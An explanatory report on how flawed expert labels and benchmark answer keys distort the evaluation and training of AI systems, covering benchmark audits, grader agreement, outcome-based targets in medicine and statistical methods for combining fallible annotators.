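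The developers had reported high accuracy, including AUCs of 0.93 for the mammogram tool and 0.99 for the bone-age tool. The hospital then tried each tool on its own patients, mostly judging the results against its own radiologists' opinions, and none of the five met expectations. Looking for reasons, the managers found that the radiologists who read the mammograms for the developers' study had not looked at earlier images of the same patients, because the developers wanted a fair comparison with the program, which saw only the current image. One manager said that the set-up was "not even close to real practice", where leaving out the earlier images would count as malpractice.

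The managers then began to doubt their own labels. When they projected one of the hospital's brain tumour outlines on a screen, they noticed patchy areas in it and disagreed about how to draw the border. There were several accepted standards, and each gave a different outline. They eventually took three tools forward. For the two breast tools, they could not decide whether the errors they saw were the tool's or the radiologist's.

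This study shows how experts come to distrust a reference, but it does not measure how often the reference was wrong. The tools might have done badly because the hospital's scanners or patients differed from those used in development. The developers of both breast tools had also based their references on more than opinion: biopsy results for the mammogram tool, and laboratory findings or a one-year follow-up for the ultrasound tool. This better evidence did not guarantee good results at the hospital.

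Other teams describe the same gap between labelling and practice. Freeman, Hammel and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling*, interviewed 12 people who worked on medical imaging programs. In a clinic, an eye doctor assessing the risk of glaucoma would consider the patient's age, family history, eye pressure and field of vision. The labellers saw only a photograph, and on one case they chose all four risk levels between them. In another project, half the labellers understood a question one way and half the other, which made at least half the data useless. The teams now test their instructions on a few experts before they collect labels in bulk.

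### Answer keys of AI benchmarks

Experts also write many of the answer keys for language model benchmarks. In the best-known early audit, published in 2021, Curtis Northcutt and colleagues looked for wrong labels in the test sets of ten widely used datasets, mostly of images and text. A program flagged labels that were unlikely according to a trained model, and people then checked them. About half of the flagged labels were wrong, and the researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of all labels were wrong on average across the datasets. The labels in these datasets were mostly for everyday objects and opinions. Recent audits of much harder questions have found far higher error rates, although their figures are not directly comparable.

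An audit's result depends heavily on how its items are chosen. Suppose the key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions, and a model correctly answers 80% of the other 950. The model will be marked wrong on 190 of those and, unless it makes the same mistakes as the key, on all 50 of the wrongly keyed questions. An auditor who examines only these 240 failures will find that the key is wrong on 21% of them, although the rate across all 1,000 questions is 5%. If the model improves to 90%, the auditor's figure rises to 34%, even though the key is the same.

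| Benchmark | What the auditors checked | Flawed items among those checked | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | All 350 problems | 147 (42%) | 42% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 problems, which a model often failed | 82 (59%) | At least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 tasks, which an automated filter had flagged | 200 or 249, depending on the reviewers | At least 27% or 34% |

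FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems by May 2026. After a human review, Epoch released a new version in June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. The review covered the whole set rather than starting from problems that AI models had failed, which would have inflated the error rate. Epoch does not say how many corrections changed the answer and how many only repaired the wording, so the effect on earlier scores is hard to judge.

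*New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Epoch had earlier found issues with two of the hardest problems while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, and credited the model with solving both. Correcting an answer key this way can introduce bias. If auditors re-examine only the problems that models fail, they will find correct answers that were marked wrong, but not wrong answers that were marked right.

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real faults in open-source software. The answer key for each problem is a set of tests that the corrected code must pass. Three software developers had reviewed each of the 500 problems, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* mentions an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% still had errors. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that the model o3 had not consistently solved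 in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each of these problems, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests, for example, imported a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

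The 82 flawed problems make up at least 16.4% of the benchmark; the true share could be higher because nobody audited 362 of the problems. The tests for those 362 are unlikely to reject many correct solutions, since o3 solved the problems consistently. But some of the tests could be so lenient that wrong solutions pass, and an audit of failures would miss them.

If no model could pass the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models had reached 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI tested had been trained on at least some of the problems or solutions.

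OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes that audit. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken, while software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks overall are broken.

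The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen to 80.3%. If the engineers are right that 34.1% of tasks are broken, the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of these probably have tests that accept incomplete work. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the researchers with AI agents named it in 4.1%. The audit also relies on expert judgement, and the two groups' views of what was wrong overlapped in only 74% of cases.

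Humanity's Last Exam is a set of about 2,500 questions written by specialists in many fields. Before any audit, the organisers gave each proposed question to leading models and kept the ones the models got wrong. By the arithmetic above, this raises the share of wrong answer keys in the exam, unless reviewers catch them afterwards. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse concluded that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. These are two of the exam's more error-prone subjects, so the figure may not hold for the rest. *HLE-Verified* (2026) offers a corrected version of the whole exam, measures how the flaws had distorted models' scores, and sets aside questions whose answers are still in dispute.

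### Agreement among professionals who grade models

OpenAI now favours having trained reviewers judge the whole of a model's work, because fixed tests are hard to get right. One example is GDPval, a 2025 benchmark in which professionals from 44 occupations compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. OpenAI reported that two human graders agreed 71% of the time and an automated grader agreed with a human one 66% of the time. For HealthBench, also from 2025, doctors wrote criteria for judging answers about health, and a language model applies them. OpenAI found that this model agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another.

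An agreement rate of 71% does not reveal how often graders are wrong. Suppose that there are no ties, that one piece of work in each pair really is better, and that each grader errs independently with probability e. Two graders agree if both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.71

If two graders agree on 71% of pairs, and they err independently and equally often, each has an error rate of about 18%. The true rate could be higher if the graders share a weakness, such as a liking for polished layout. If the items in some pairs are equally good, or the choice is a matter of taste, part of the disagreement is not error. The 71% figure doesn't show which of these is true, so a developer has to look at why the graders differ.

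### Separating error from honest disagreement

Giving an expert the same case twice, some weeks apart, is a simple way to find slips. If the two answers differ and the expert can't explain why, at least one was probably a mistake. Sylolypavan and colleagues propose hiding the repeated cases among new ones. Repeating cases would not have made C2 and C8 agree, since each seems to have followed a consistent rule.

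Some disagreements disappear when experts get more evidence or a clearer question. The retina specialists resolved many of theirs by defining the grades more precisely. Calling the original labels errors can be misleading in such cases, because the graders may have been answering slightly different questions. The inconsistency still harms a program trained on all of their labels.

Experts can also agree about the facts but choose different labels. Freeman and colleagues report that some labellers lean towards catching every case and others towards avoiding false alarms, especially when the instructions do not say which matters more. Suppose two doctors both think that a patient has a 20% chance of glaucoma. If one refers anyone above 10% and the other anyone above 30%, they give opposite labels. A developer can remove this disagreement by asking for the probability or by stating which mistake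 is worse. When the aim is to miss as few cases as possible, one of Freeman and colleagues' interviewees prefers to ask whether a condition can be ruled out.

No further evidence would settle some questions. Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* discusses a dataset in which people labelled the emotions in 58,000 online comments. Five people read the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" and gave five different answers, ranging from gratitude to excitement. The researchers kept any emotion that at least two people had chosen, so the official label became "approval", which three of the five had not picked. A model trained on such labels matched them better than 87% of the annotators did. Kucharski argues that the model had at best learned the researchers' rule for combining votes.

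He suggests that developers decide openly what they want to predict: one particular expert's judgement, the result of a stated voting rule, or the full range of answers that people give. The last option records disagreement. It suits questions of taste, but on a question of fact a minority may be right, as when one specialist spots a microaneurysm that two colleagues have missed.

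## Replacing expert opinion with recorded outcomes

An audit by more careful experts can miss a mistake that the auditors also make. Developers can instead train a system on what later happened, such as whether a patient had a heart attack within a month, or on what the patient reports. If the system and the experts disagree about a kind of case, later records may show which was right. *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2017) describes a shift from automating routine tasks, such as reading retinal photographs, to predicting outcomes and helping doctors decide whom to test and treat.

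### Predicting patients' pain instead of the radiologist's grade

Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays on the five-step Kellgren–Lawrence scale. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage that the grade doesn't capture. The second explanation is plausible because the scale's developers worked with white British patients in the 1950s.

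Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) reports how a team that included the computer scientist Jure Leskovec tried to settle the question by training a network to predict, from the X-ray alone, how much pain the patient reported in that knee. The pain score came from a questionnaire and ran from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning worse pain. The researchers trained the network on 25,049 observations from 2,877 patients and tested it on 11,320 observations from 1,295 others. During training, the network also had to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other features of the X-ray, which guided it towards medically relevant details. The experts' labels were still useful, although they were no longer the main target.

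The researchers then compared patients with equally severe arthritis, measuring severity first by the radiologist's grade and then by the network's prediction:

| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | Gap at equal grade | Gap at equal prediction | Explained by grade | Explained by network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
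| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

A network could produce such results without detecting anything wrong in the knee. It might, for instance, infer a patient's race or weight from the X-ray and predict more pain for groups that report more. So the researchers checked whether its predictions still tracked pain among patients of the same race, income and education. They did, though the coefficient fell from 0.94 to 0.83. It was 0.77 after adjusting for age, sex, body mass, clinic and several other factors. At clinics it had not trained on, the network explained 31% of the racial gap on average, compared with 7% for the grade. Among patients who started with the same pain, those with worse predictions were more likely to be in severe pain later.

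The result also depended on whether the training set included Black patients. Trained without any, the network explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times as much when training sets of the same size included them.

Pain is subjective and has many causes, and the network explained only 16% of the variation in it, against 10% for the grade. More than half of the racial gap remained unexplained. The results show that X-rays contain information about pain that the grade leaves out, but not that the features the network uses cause the pain, and the researchers could not say what those features are. Leskovec's claim, quoted by Stanford HAI, that "The pain is in the knee" therefore goes further than the evidence.

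The results also don't show that the radiologists misread the X-rays. The radiologists may have applied the scale correctly, in which case the error lies in treating the grade as a full measure of painful damage. The choice of measure could affect treatment. If surgeons considered patients with severe pain and severe arthritis for knee replacement, using the network's measure of severity instead of the radiologists' grade would raise the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible from 11% to 22%. The researchers call this analysis speculative because nobody has tested whether the newly eligible patients would benefit from surgery.

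### Tests for heart attack

The outcome is less subjective with a heart attack. In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2019), Mullainathan and Obermeyer examined 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital between 2010 and 2015 to find out whether doctors were testing the right patients for a new blockage in the heart's arteries. The definitive test, catheterisation, is invasive and costs tens of thousands of dollars. Some patients first have a cheaper stress test, which monitors the heart under exertion.

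Doctors ordered one of these tests after 2.9% of visits. Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted a test as positive if the patient then received a stent (a tube that reopens the artery) or open-heart surgery. By this measure, 14.6% of the tests were positive. They trained a model to predict the result from 16,405 pieces of information available at the start of the visit, and examined its predictions for patients who were not in the training data.

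Tests were positive for 1% of the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk and 55% of the tenth with the highest. Using published estimates of the benefits of treatment, the researchers calculated what the tests cost for each year of life gained. The average was $89,714, which looks acceptable by the usual American standards, but the cost was $1,352,466 in the fifth of patients with the lowest predicted risk and $46,017 in the highest fifth. About 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life gained, a common limit for deciding whether a treatment is worth paying for.

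The model also showed how the doctors' judgement differed from the actual risk. The simple statistical model that best predicted which patients the doctors would test used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted the test results used 224. The doctors also gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. A system trained to imitate their decisions would probably learn to judge risk in the same simplified way.

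### Patients whom nobody tested

Researchers can find wasted tests fairly easily, because every tested patient has a result. It is harder to find patients who should have been tested but weren't, because they have no test result. This is known as the selective labels problem, in which an outcome is recorded only if the expert made a particular decision.

Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, but 200 of them look pale, which nobody writes down. Doctors test exactly those 200 and find 60 blockages. Of the 800 patients they don't test, 16 have a blockage.

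| | Patients | Blockages | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Not tested | 800 | 16, unknown to the hospital | 2% |
| All | 1,000 | 76 | 7.6% |

A model trained on the test results learns that patients with this record have a 30% risk of a blockage. It therefore predicts 240 blockages among the untested patients, 15 times the true number, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the doctors had missed hundreds of cases. Testing more pale patients would not correct this error. The rate among all 1,000 patients could be anything from 6%, if no untested patient had a blockage, to 86%, if all of them did, and the test results alone cannot narrow that range.

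The usual correction gives more weight to results from patients who were unlikely to be tested. If doctors test one in five patients of a certain type, each result counts five times. This works if the records contain everything relevant that influenced the doctors, and if every type of patient has some chance of being tested. In the example, the records do not include paleness, so weighting every result by five still gives a rate of 30%.

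Mullainathan and Obermeyer encountered the same problem. Doctors had tested only 38.3% of patients in the group with the highest predicted risk. The patients held back from training included 266 with positive tests. Taken at face value, the model's predictions implied another 2,738 positives among high-risk patients who had not been tested. The researchers considered this figure implausible. The doctors had information that the model lacked, including electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. When the researchers added these recordings for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients, including all the untested patients at highest risk.

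They therefore used the model only to pick out groups of patients, and then counted how many of the untested ones died, had a dangerous heart rhythm, or were diagnosed with heart damage or a blockage over the next 30 days. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk of such events is above 2%. Among all eligible untested patients the rate was 1.1%, so most of the decisions not to test were reasonable. But the rate was 15.6% among untested patients whose predicted risk matched that of the top tenth of tested patients, and 6.8% in the next group down. Together these two groups made up less than 1% of the untested.

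The doctors might have recognised the danger but thought these patients too frail for treatment, although Mullainathan and Obermeyer had already excluded people with signs of serious frailty. They also looked at high-risk patients who had not even had an ECG, a cheap and harmless test that doctors give to anyone they suspect of a heart problem. The rate among these patients was 4.3%, still more than twice the guideline threshold, so doctors seem to have overlooked the risk in at least some cases.

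### Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers

Experts differ in how readily they act, and these differences reveal some of the missing outcomes. Suppose three doctors each see 1,000 patients, assigned at random:

| Doctor | Patients tested | Blockages found | Extra tests | Extra blockages found | Yield of extra tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | | | |
| B | 200 | 60 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
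| C | 400 | 70 | 200 | 10 | 5% |

Because the three groups of patients are similar, the comparison shows roughly what doctor A would gain by testing as many patients as doctor B. This assumes that the doctors are equally good at choosing whom to test. If B is better at this, some of the 20 extra blockages come from choosing the right patients rather than from more tests.

The same differences let us compare a model with an expert fairly, using a method called contraction. Doctor C has results for 400 patients. We take the 200 that the model ranks as most at risk and count the blockages. If there are 65, the model has done better than doctor B, who found 60 with the same number of tests. Nobody has to guess a result, because all 400 patients were tested. However, doctor C has already ruled out 600 patients, which helps the model, so the comparison is fairest when the most lenient expert tests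 nearly everyone.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared emergency patients who arrived during different staff shifts. The nurses who assess arriving patients can influence which of them a doctor tests, and a patient's time of arrival determines which nurses are on duty. On average, patients who arrived during high-testing shifts did no better over the following year. But among patients with the highest predicted risk, the one-year death rate was about 2.5 percentage points lower for those who arrived during the highest-testing shifts than for those who arrived during the lowest-testing shifts, a reduction of roughly a third.

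This is the most direct evidence that doctors were testing too few high-risk patients, because it measures the effect of more testing on their health. It holds only if the shifts don't differ in other ways that affect high-risk patients. The patients' recorded characteristics were similar across shifts, apart from a very small difference in predicted risk. The comparison also provides no information about patients whom no shift would test. Estimates of how many additional tests would be worthwhile therefore range widely, from 15.6% to 99.5% of the number that doctors already perform.

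Mullainathan and Obermeyer also found both too much and too little testing in national insurance data, but those data contained no ECGs and did not let them repeat the comparison between shifts.

### Health costs as a stand-in for need

An outcome can be recorded accurately and still be the wrong target. American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the most widely used in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). They found that, at the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.

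The algorithm predicted what each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But because access to care is unequal, less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on its White patients and $1,600 on its Black patients. A predicted cost of $8,000 then means four conditions for a White patient and five for a Black patient. The prediction could be exactly right for both, so testing the algorithm against actual costs would not reveal the problem.

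According to Obermeyer and colleagues, removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. The new target reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, or by 84% according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*. Most of the disparity therefore came from the choice of target, and the developers could fix it without having doctors label patients.

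Recorded outcomes can also depend on the experts they are meant to replace. In the heart study, a test counted as positive if a cardiologist then decided to treat the patient, so unnecessary treatment would make testing look more useful than it was. Mullainathan and Obermeyer point out that this would make them undercount wasted tests. Their evidence of missed patients avoids the problem because it does not use test results. In other cases, an expert's belief can produce the outcome that seems to confirm it. If doctors withdraw treatment from patients they expect to die, more of those patients will die, and a model trained on the deaths will learn to make the same predictions.

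### Combining experts' decisions with outcomes

If both experts and recorded outcomes are flawed, a developer might use each where it is more reliable. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposed learning from experts' decisions in cases where the experts consistently agree. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) developed the idea in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* and tested it on calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

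In one county, child welfare hotline workers decide which calls social workers should investigate, with help from a model that predicts whether a child will be removed from home. But some at-risk children need help without being removed, and a model trained on removals gives them too little priority. The county also has no recorded outcome for a call if the hotline worker decides against an investigation.

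De-Arteaga and colleagues first train a model to predict the workers' decisions, and select the cases where it gives one decision a probability of at least 95%. Only one worker handles each call, and workers on night shifts may handle different kinds of calls than their colleagues do, so such a prediction might reflect one person's habits. They therefore estimate how each prediction would change if one worker's past decisions counted slightly more, and keep the cases where the prediction would hardly change or where many workers' decisions support it. Finally, they train a new model, using the workers' decisions as labels for those cases and recorded outcomes for the rest.

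Replacing recorded outcomes with experts' decisions where the experts agree improves the labels if those decisions match the intended target more often than the outcomes do. Suppose the experts agree on 200 of 1,000 cases. If their decisions are right on 180 of those 200 and the recorded outcomes are right on 140, the replacement reduces the number of wrong labels among them from 60 to 20.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the method on emergency-department records with 20 simulated experts. They stipulated which patients really needed priority: those who would be admitted to hospital, those in severe pain and those over 65. The recorded outcome covered only hospital admission. The table shows each model's AUC for picking out the patients who needed priority:

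| Simulated experts | Trained on outcomes | Trained on experts' decisions | Trained on the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess on one group of patients, accurate on the rest | 0.796 | 0.544 | 0.858 |
| Half of them turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.669 | 0.816 |
| All of them turn away 80% of women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.807 |
| All of them turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.544 | 0.602 |

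The combination worked best in the first row because the experts' guesses on one group were too inconsistent to use, while their reliable decisions supplied information missing from the outcome. It also withstood the biases in the second and third rows, where the experts' decisions about women were not predictable enough to count as consistent. In the last row, all the experts shared an absolute bias, which the method treated as knowledge, and the resulting model was far worse than one trained on outcomes alone.

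No amount of data on the experts' decisions can show whether they agree because of shared bias or shared knowledge. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest comparing how often the model selects each group before and after adding the experts' decisions. In the last simulation, the gap between the selection rates of women and men shifted by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points in the other simulations of bias. A large shift is a warning sign of shared bias but doesn't prove it, because correcting a biased outcome such as health costs would also change how often each group is selected.

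On 46,544 real hotline calls, the model trained on removals predicted removals better than the one trained on workers' decisions. The second model was better at identifying families who were later offered services and cases where a social worker judged the allegations to be well founded. The combined model did better than the first on both of these measures and predicted removals about as well. This suggests that the workers had recognised kinds of risk that removals do not capture. However, the two measures also depend on social workers' judgement, and these social workers may share the hotline workers' assumptions. Both measures were also recorded only for calls that workers had chosen to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues do not recommend using the method in child welfare without a broader assessment.

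The combined method is most attractive where experts always decide against a test, because no test results exist for those patients, but it is also most dangerous there. If doctors nearly always left a recognisable group of high-risk heart patients untested, the method would treat the doctors' agreement as evidence that these patients needed no test. A developer could check for this by following untested patients, as Mullainathan and Obermeyer did, before using the doctors' decisions as labels.

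## Estimating the truth from several fallible judges or a small trusted sample

For many patients, no recorded outcome ever settles the diagnosis, so a developer has only the opinions of several experts. Statisticians can estimate both the right answers and each expert's error rates using only the pattern of agreement among them. If the developer can also get a small sample of more trustworthy labels, other methods can use it to correct a model's training or its score.

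### Guess, estimate, reweight

A majority vote counts every judge equally, so two careless doctors outvote one excellent one. Giving the better doctor more weight means knowing who is better, which seems to require the right answers. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way round this in 1979. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, describe the usual steps:

1. Give each patient a provisional probability of being ill, equal to the share of doctors who said so.
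2. Treat these probabilities as correct and calculate each doctor's sensitivity and specificity. A patient with a 60% chance of being ill counts as 0.6 of an ill patient and 0.4 of a healthy one.
3. Recalculate each patient's probability, using the doctors' answers and their estimated error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

In the third step, the method can overrule a majority. Suppose 30% of patients are ill. Doctor A has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95, while B and C each have a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9. A says a patient is ill, but B and C say the patient is healthy.

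| | If the patient is ill | If the patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Chance that A says ill | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Chance that B says healthy | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Chance that C says healthy | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.0432 | 0.0284 |

The probability that the patient is ill is 0.0432/(0.0432 + 0.0284), or about 60%, although the majority says healthy. A's "ill" outweighs the other two verdicts because A seldom raises a false alarm, while B and C miss 40% of ill patients. B and C together can still outweigh A, the best doctor. If A said healthy and they both said ill, the probability of illness would be 62%.

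Each round fits the doctors' answers at least as well as the last, but the process can stop at a solution that is better than those close to it and still not the best overall. Raykar and colleagues suggest restarting from several guesses. Swapping "ill" and "healthy" throughout a solution also always gives another that fits equally well. Starting from the majority vote usually leads to the right one, as long as the majority is right more often than not.

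### Two tests in two populations

In 1980, Hui and Walter proposed a way to estimate the error rates of just two tests by applying both to everyone in two populations, such as a hospital's patients and the people in a screening programme. Gutierrez and Papa (2026), in *Ensemble‐based label adjudication (EBLA)*, list this design among the established ways to handle an imperfect reference standard.

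In each population, a person can be positive on both tests, on the first only, on the second only or on neither. These four shares add up to 1, so each population supplies three independent numbers, and the two together supply six. There are also six unknowns: the prevalence in each population, and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. The share who test positive on both, for example, gives the equation

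share positive on both = π s₁ s₂ + (1 − π)(1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)

where π is the prevalence, s₁ and s₂ are the sensitivities, and c₁ and c₂ are the specificities. With one population there would be three equations for five unknowns. Three tests in one population also work, with seven equations for seven unknowns.

The prevalences have to differ, because otherwise the second population only repeats the first three equations. The error rates have to be the same in both populations, but they may not be, since hospital patients often have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect. The equation also multiplies s₁ by s₂, which is correct only if the tests' errors are independent given the truth. Dawid and Skene's method makes the same assumption.

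### A blind spot that the judges share

Independence fails when experts have learned the same habits. Suppose two doctors trained at the same school, which never taught them to recognise a form of the disease that affects a fifth of ill patients. They treat these patients as healthy. Each catches 90% of the other ill patients and raises false alarms for 5% of healthy people, and apart from the blind spot their errors are independent. Hui and Walter's equations then give these results:

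| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence in the hospital | 30% | 24% |
| Prevalence in the screening programme | 10% | 8% |
| Each doctor's sensitivity | 73% | 90% |
| Each doctor's specificity | 95% | 95% |

The estimates fit the data perfectly, so checking the fit would not reveal the mistake. In effect, the estimates describe only the part of the disease that these doctors can see.

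Even adding a perfect third test may not help. Suppose the hospital adds a scan that detects every case, and a statistician applies Dawid and Skene's method to the scan and the two doctors. In the best fit, the prevalence is still 24%. The scan's extra detections are treated as false alarms, which lowers its estimated specificity to 92%, even though it is the only judge without the blind spot. Comparing the hospital with the screening programme could expose the problem, because the scan's apparent false-alarm rate would be 8% in the hospital but only 2% in the programme.

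Errors can also be correlated without a shared misconception. Raykar and colleagues concede that radiologists' answers are not really independent, because nearly all radiologists recognise an advanced cancer. They also concede that a radiologist's accuracy varies, since some are especially good at finding certain kinds of lesion.

### Learning the judges and the classifier together

Dawid and Skene's method uses only the doctors' answers, while Raykar and colleagues also use the image. They train a classifier on the images while estimating the doctors' error rates, and its output for each image replaces the overall prevalence in the calculation. In the earlier example, where A said ill and B and C said healthy, a classifier output of 60% would raise the final probability of illness from 60% to 84%, and an output of 10% would lower it to 28%. The new probabilities then become the classifier's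 training labels for the next round.

In their experiments this worked better than majority voting or estimating the labels first and training a classifier afterwards. It can also reinforce a common mistake. If most graders mistake dust for microaneurysms, the classifier can learn to do the same. Its output then agrees with them and lowers the estimated accuracy of the grader who recognised the dust.

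Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, in *Who Said What* (2018), tried a different design on retinal photographs. Their network has 31 sets of outputs, one for each of the 30 ophthalmologists who had graded at least 1,000 photographs and one for all the rest. Each set learns to predict what that doctor would say. The researchers then either average the predictions or learn a weight for each doctor. They tested the networks on 3,547 photographs with grades that three retina specialists had adjudicated, and averaged ten training runs for each design:

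| Training method | Photographs given the wrong grade, of five |
|---|---|
| Predict the doctors' average opinion | 23.83% |
| The same, with labels re-estimated by a method like Dawid and Skene's | 23.74% |
| Predict each doctor separately, then average equally | 21.86% |
| Predict each doctor separately, with a correction for grading errors | 22.76% |
| Predict each doctor separately, then use learned weights | 20.58% |

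Re-estimating the labels hardly helped, but modelling each doctor separately and weighting them cut errors by about a seventh. Guan and colleagues suggest that predicting 31 opinions gives the network more to learn from each photograph. Weights that varied by image did slightly worse than fixed ones.

The evidence is fairly strong because the researchers excluded from training every grade by a doctor who had also graded test photographs. But they had no adjudicated labels for setting the weights, so they chose weights that made a combination of the other doctors' predicted opinions match the grades each photograph had received. A doctor therefore gains weight by helping to predict colleagues' grades, which is a good sign of skill only when the colleagues are usually right.

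### Keeping a distribution over answers

All these methods try to find one right label per case. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, argue that a test set should record how uncertain each label is. They distinguish two sources of uncertainty. The experts may be careless or too few, which more or better experts can fix. The photograph may also contain too little information to decide the label, in which case no number of experts will help.

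Suppose two dermatologists diagnose eczema from a photograph and a third diagnoses psoriasis. A majority vote records "eczema" and discards the dissenting diagnosis. Stutz and colleagues instead treat the three answers as a small sample of expert opinion and calculate how likely each diagnosis is to be the leading one among experts. If these are the only two candidates and neither is favored beforehand, eczema has a 69% probability of leading. A program then scores 0.69 points on this case for answering "eczema" and 0.31 for answering "psoriasis".

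The result depends on how much the developer trusts each expert. If each answer counts as much as five independent ones, the probability that eczema ranks first rises to 89%. Stutz and colleagues found no reliable way to set this level of trust, so they recommend reporting scores across a range of settings.

They applied the approach to a set of skin photographs for which dermatologists had listed possible conditions in order of likelihood. A large share of the cases were seriously uncertain. The usual method of scoring programs against a single top diagnosis had greatly overestimated their performance. Changing the reliability setting moved scores by several percentage points, enough to affect which program a developer would choose.

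A distribution protects against false precision where experts disagree, but it still gives high confidence to a wrong diagnosis if they all agree on it. Stutz and colleagues also assume that the experts answer independently, and they infer the distribution from the answers without using the image. If three dermatologists happened to agree about a photograph that was too ambiguous to diagnose, the method would treat it as clear.

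### When most of the annotators are bad

A 2026 experiment tested what happens to voting and to Dawid and Skene's method when reliable annotators are in the minority. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, train a language model and estimate each annotator's expertise at the same time. They assume that an annotator with expertise β gives a certain label, out of K options, with probability

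β × (model's probability for that label) + (1 − β)/K

So the annotator either follows the model's best understanding of the task or guesses at random. Suppose there are four options and the model gives an annotator's label a probability of 5%. The formula gives that label a 7% chance if β is 0.9 and a 23% chance if β is 0.1. Raising the model's own probability to 50% raises these figures to 47.5% and 27.5%. Training therefore pushes the model strongly towards the first annotator's label and hardly at all towards the second's. The method works even with one label per question, when a majority vote is impossible.

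In the hardest test, one simulated annotator was right 90% of the time and two were right 10% of the time, and all three labelled every question. The table shows the percentage of new questions that a model of 250 million parameters then answered correctly:

| Question set | Options | All labels, unweighted | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene | Learned expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 4 | 35.8 | 40.9 | 26.7 | 44.5 |
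| OpenBookQA | 4 | 44.9 | 43.0 | 19.4 | 56.6 |
| PIQA | 2 | 48.1 | 39.3 | 35.1 | 64.8 |
| RiddleSense | 5 | 32.1 | 33.2 | 19.8 | 39.4 |
| PubMedQA | 3 | 35.2 | 28.5 | 18.6 | 60.8 |

Dawid and Skene's method came last on every set. Ghiasvand and colleagues call the two bad annotators "near-random", but they were right less often than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. On two-option questions, the majority would be right only about 17% of the time. A method that starts from the vote will then probably reach a reversed solution that rates the good annotator as the bad one. Learned expertise guards against this because its lowest possible β stands for random guessing, so training can ignore a bad annotator but cannot reverse the answers. The model's existing knowledge may also help it favour the right annotator.

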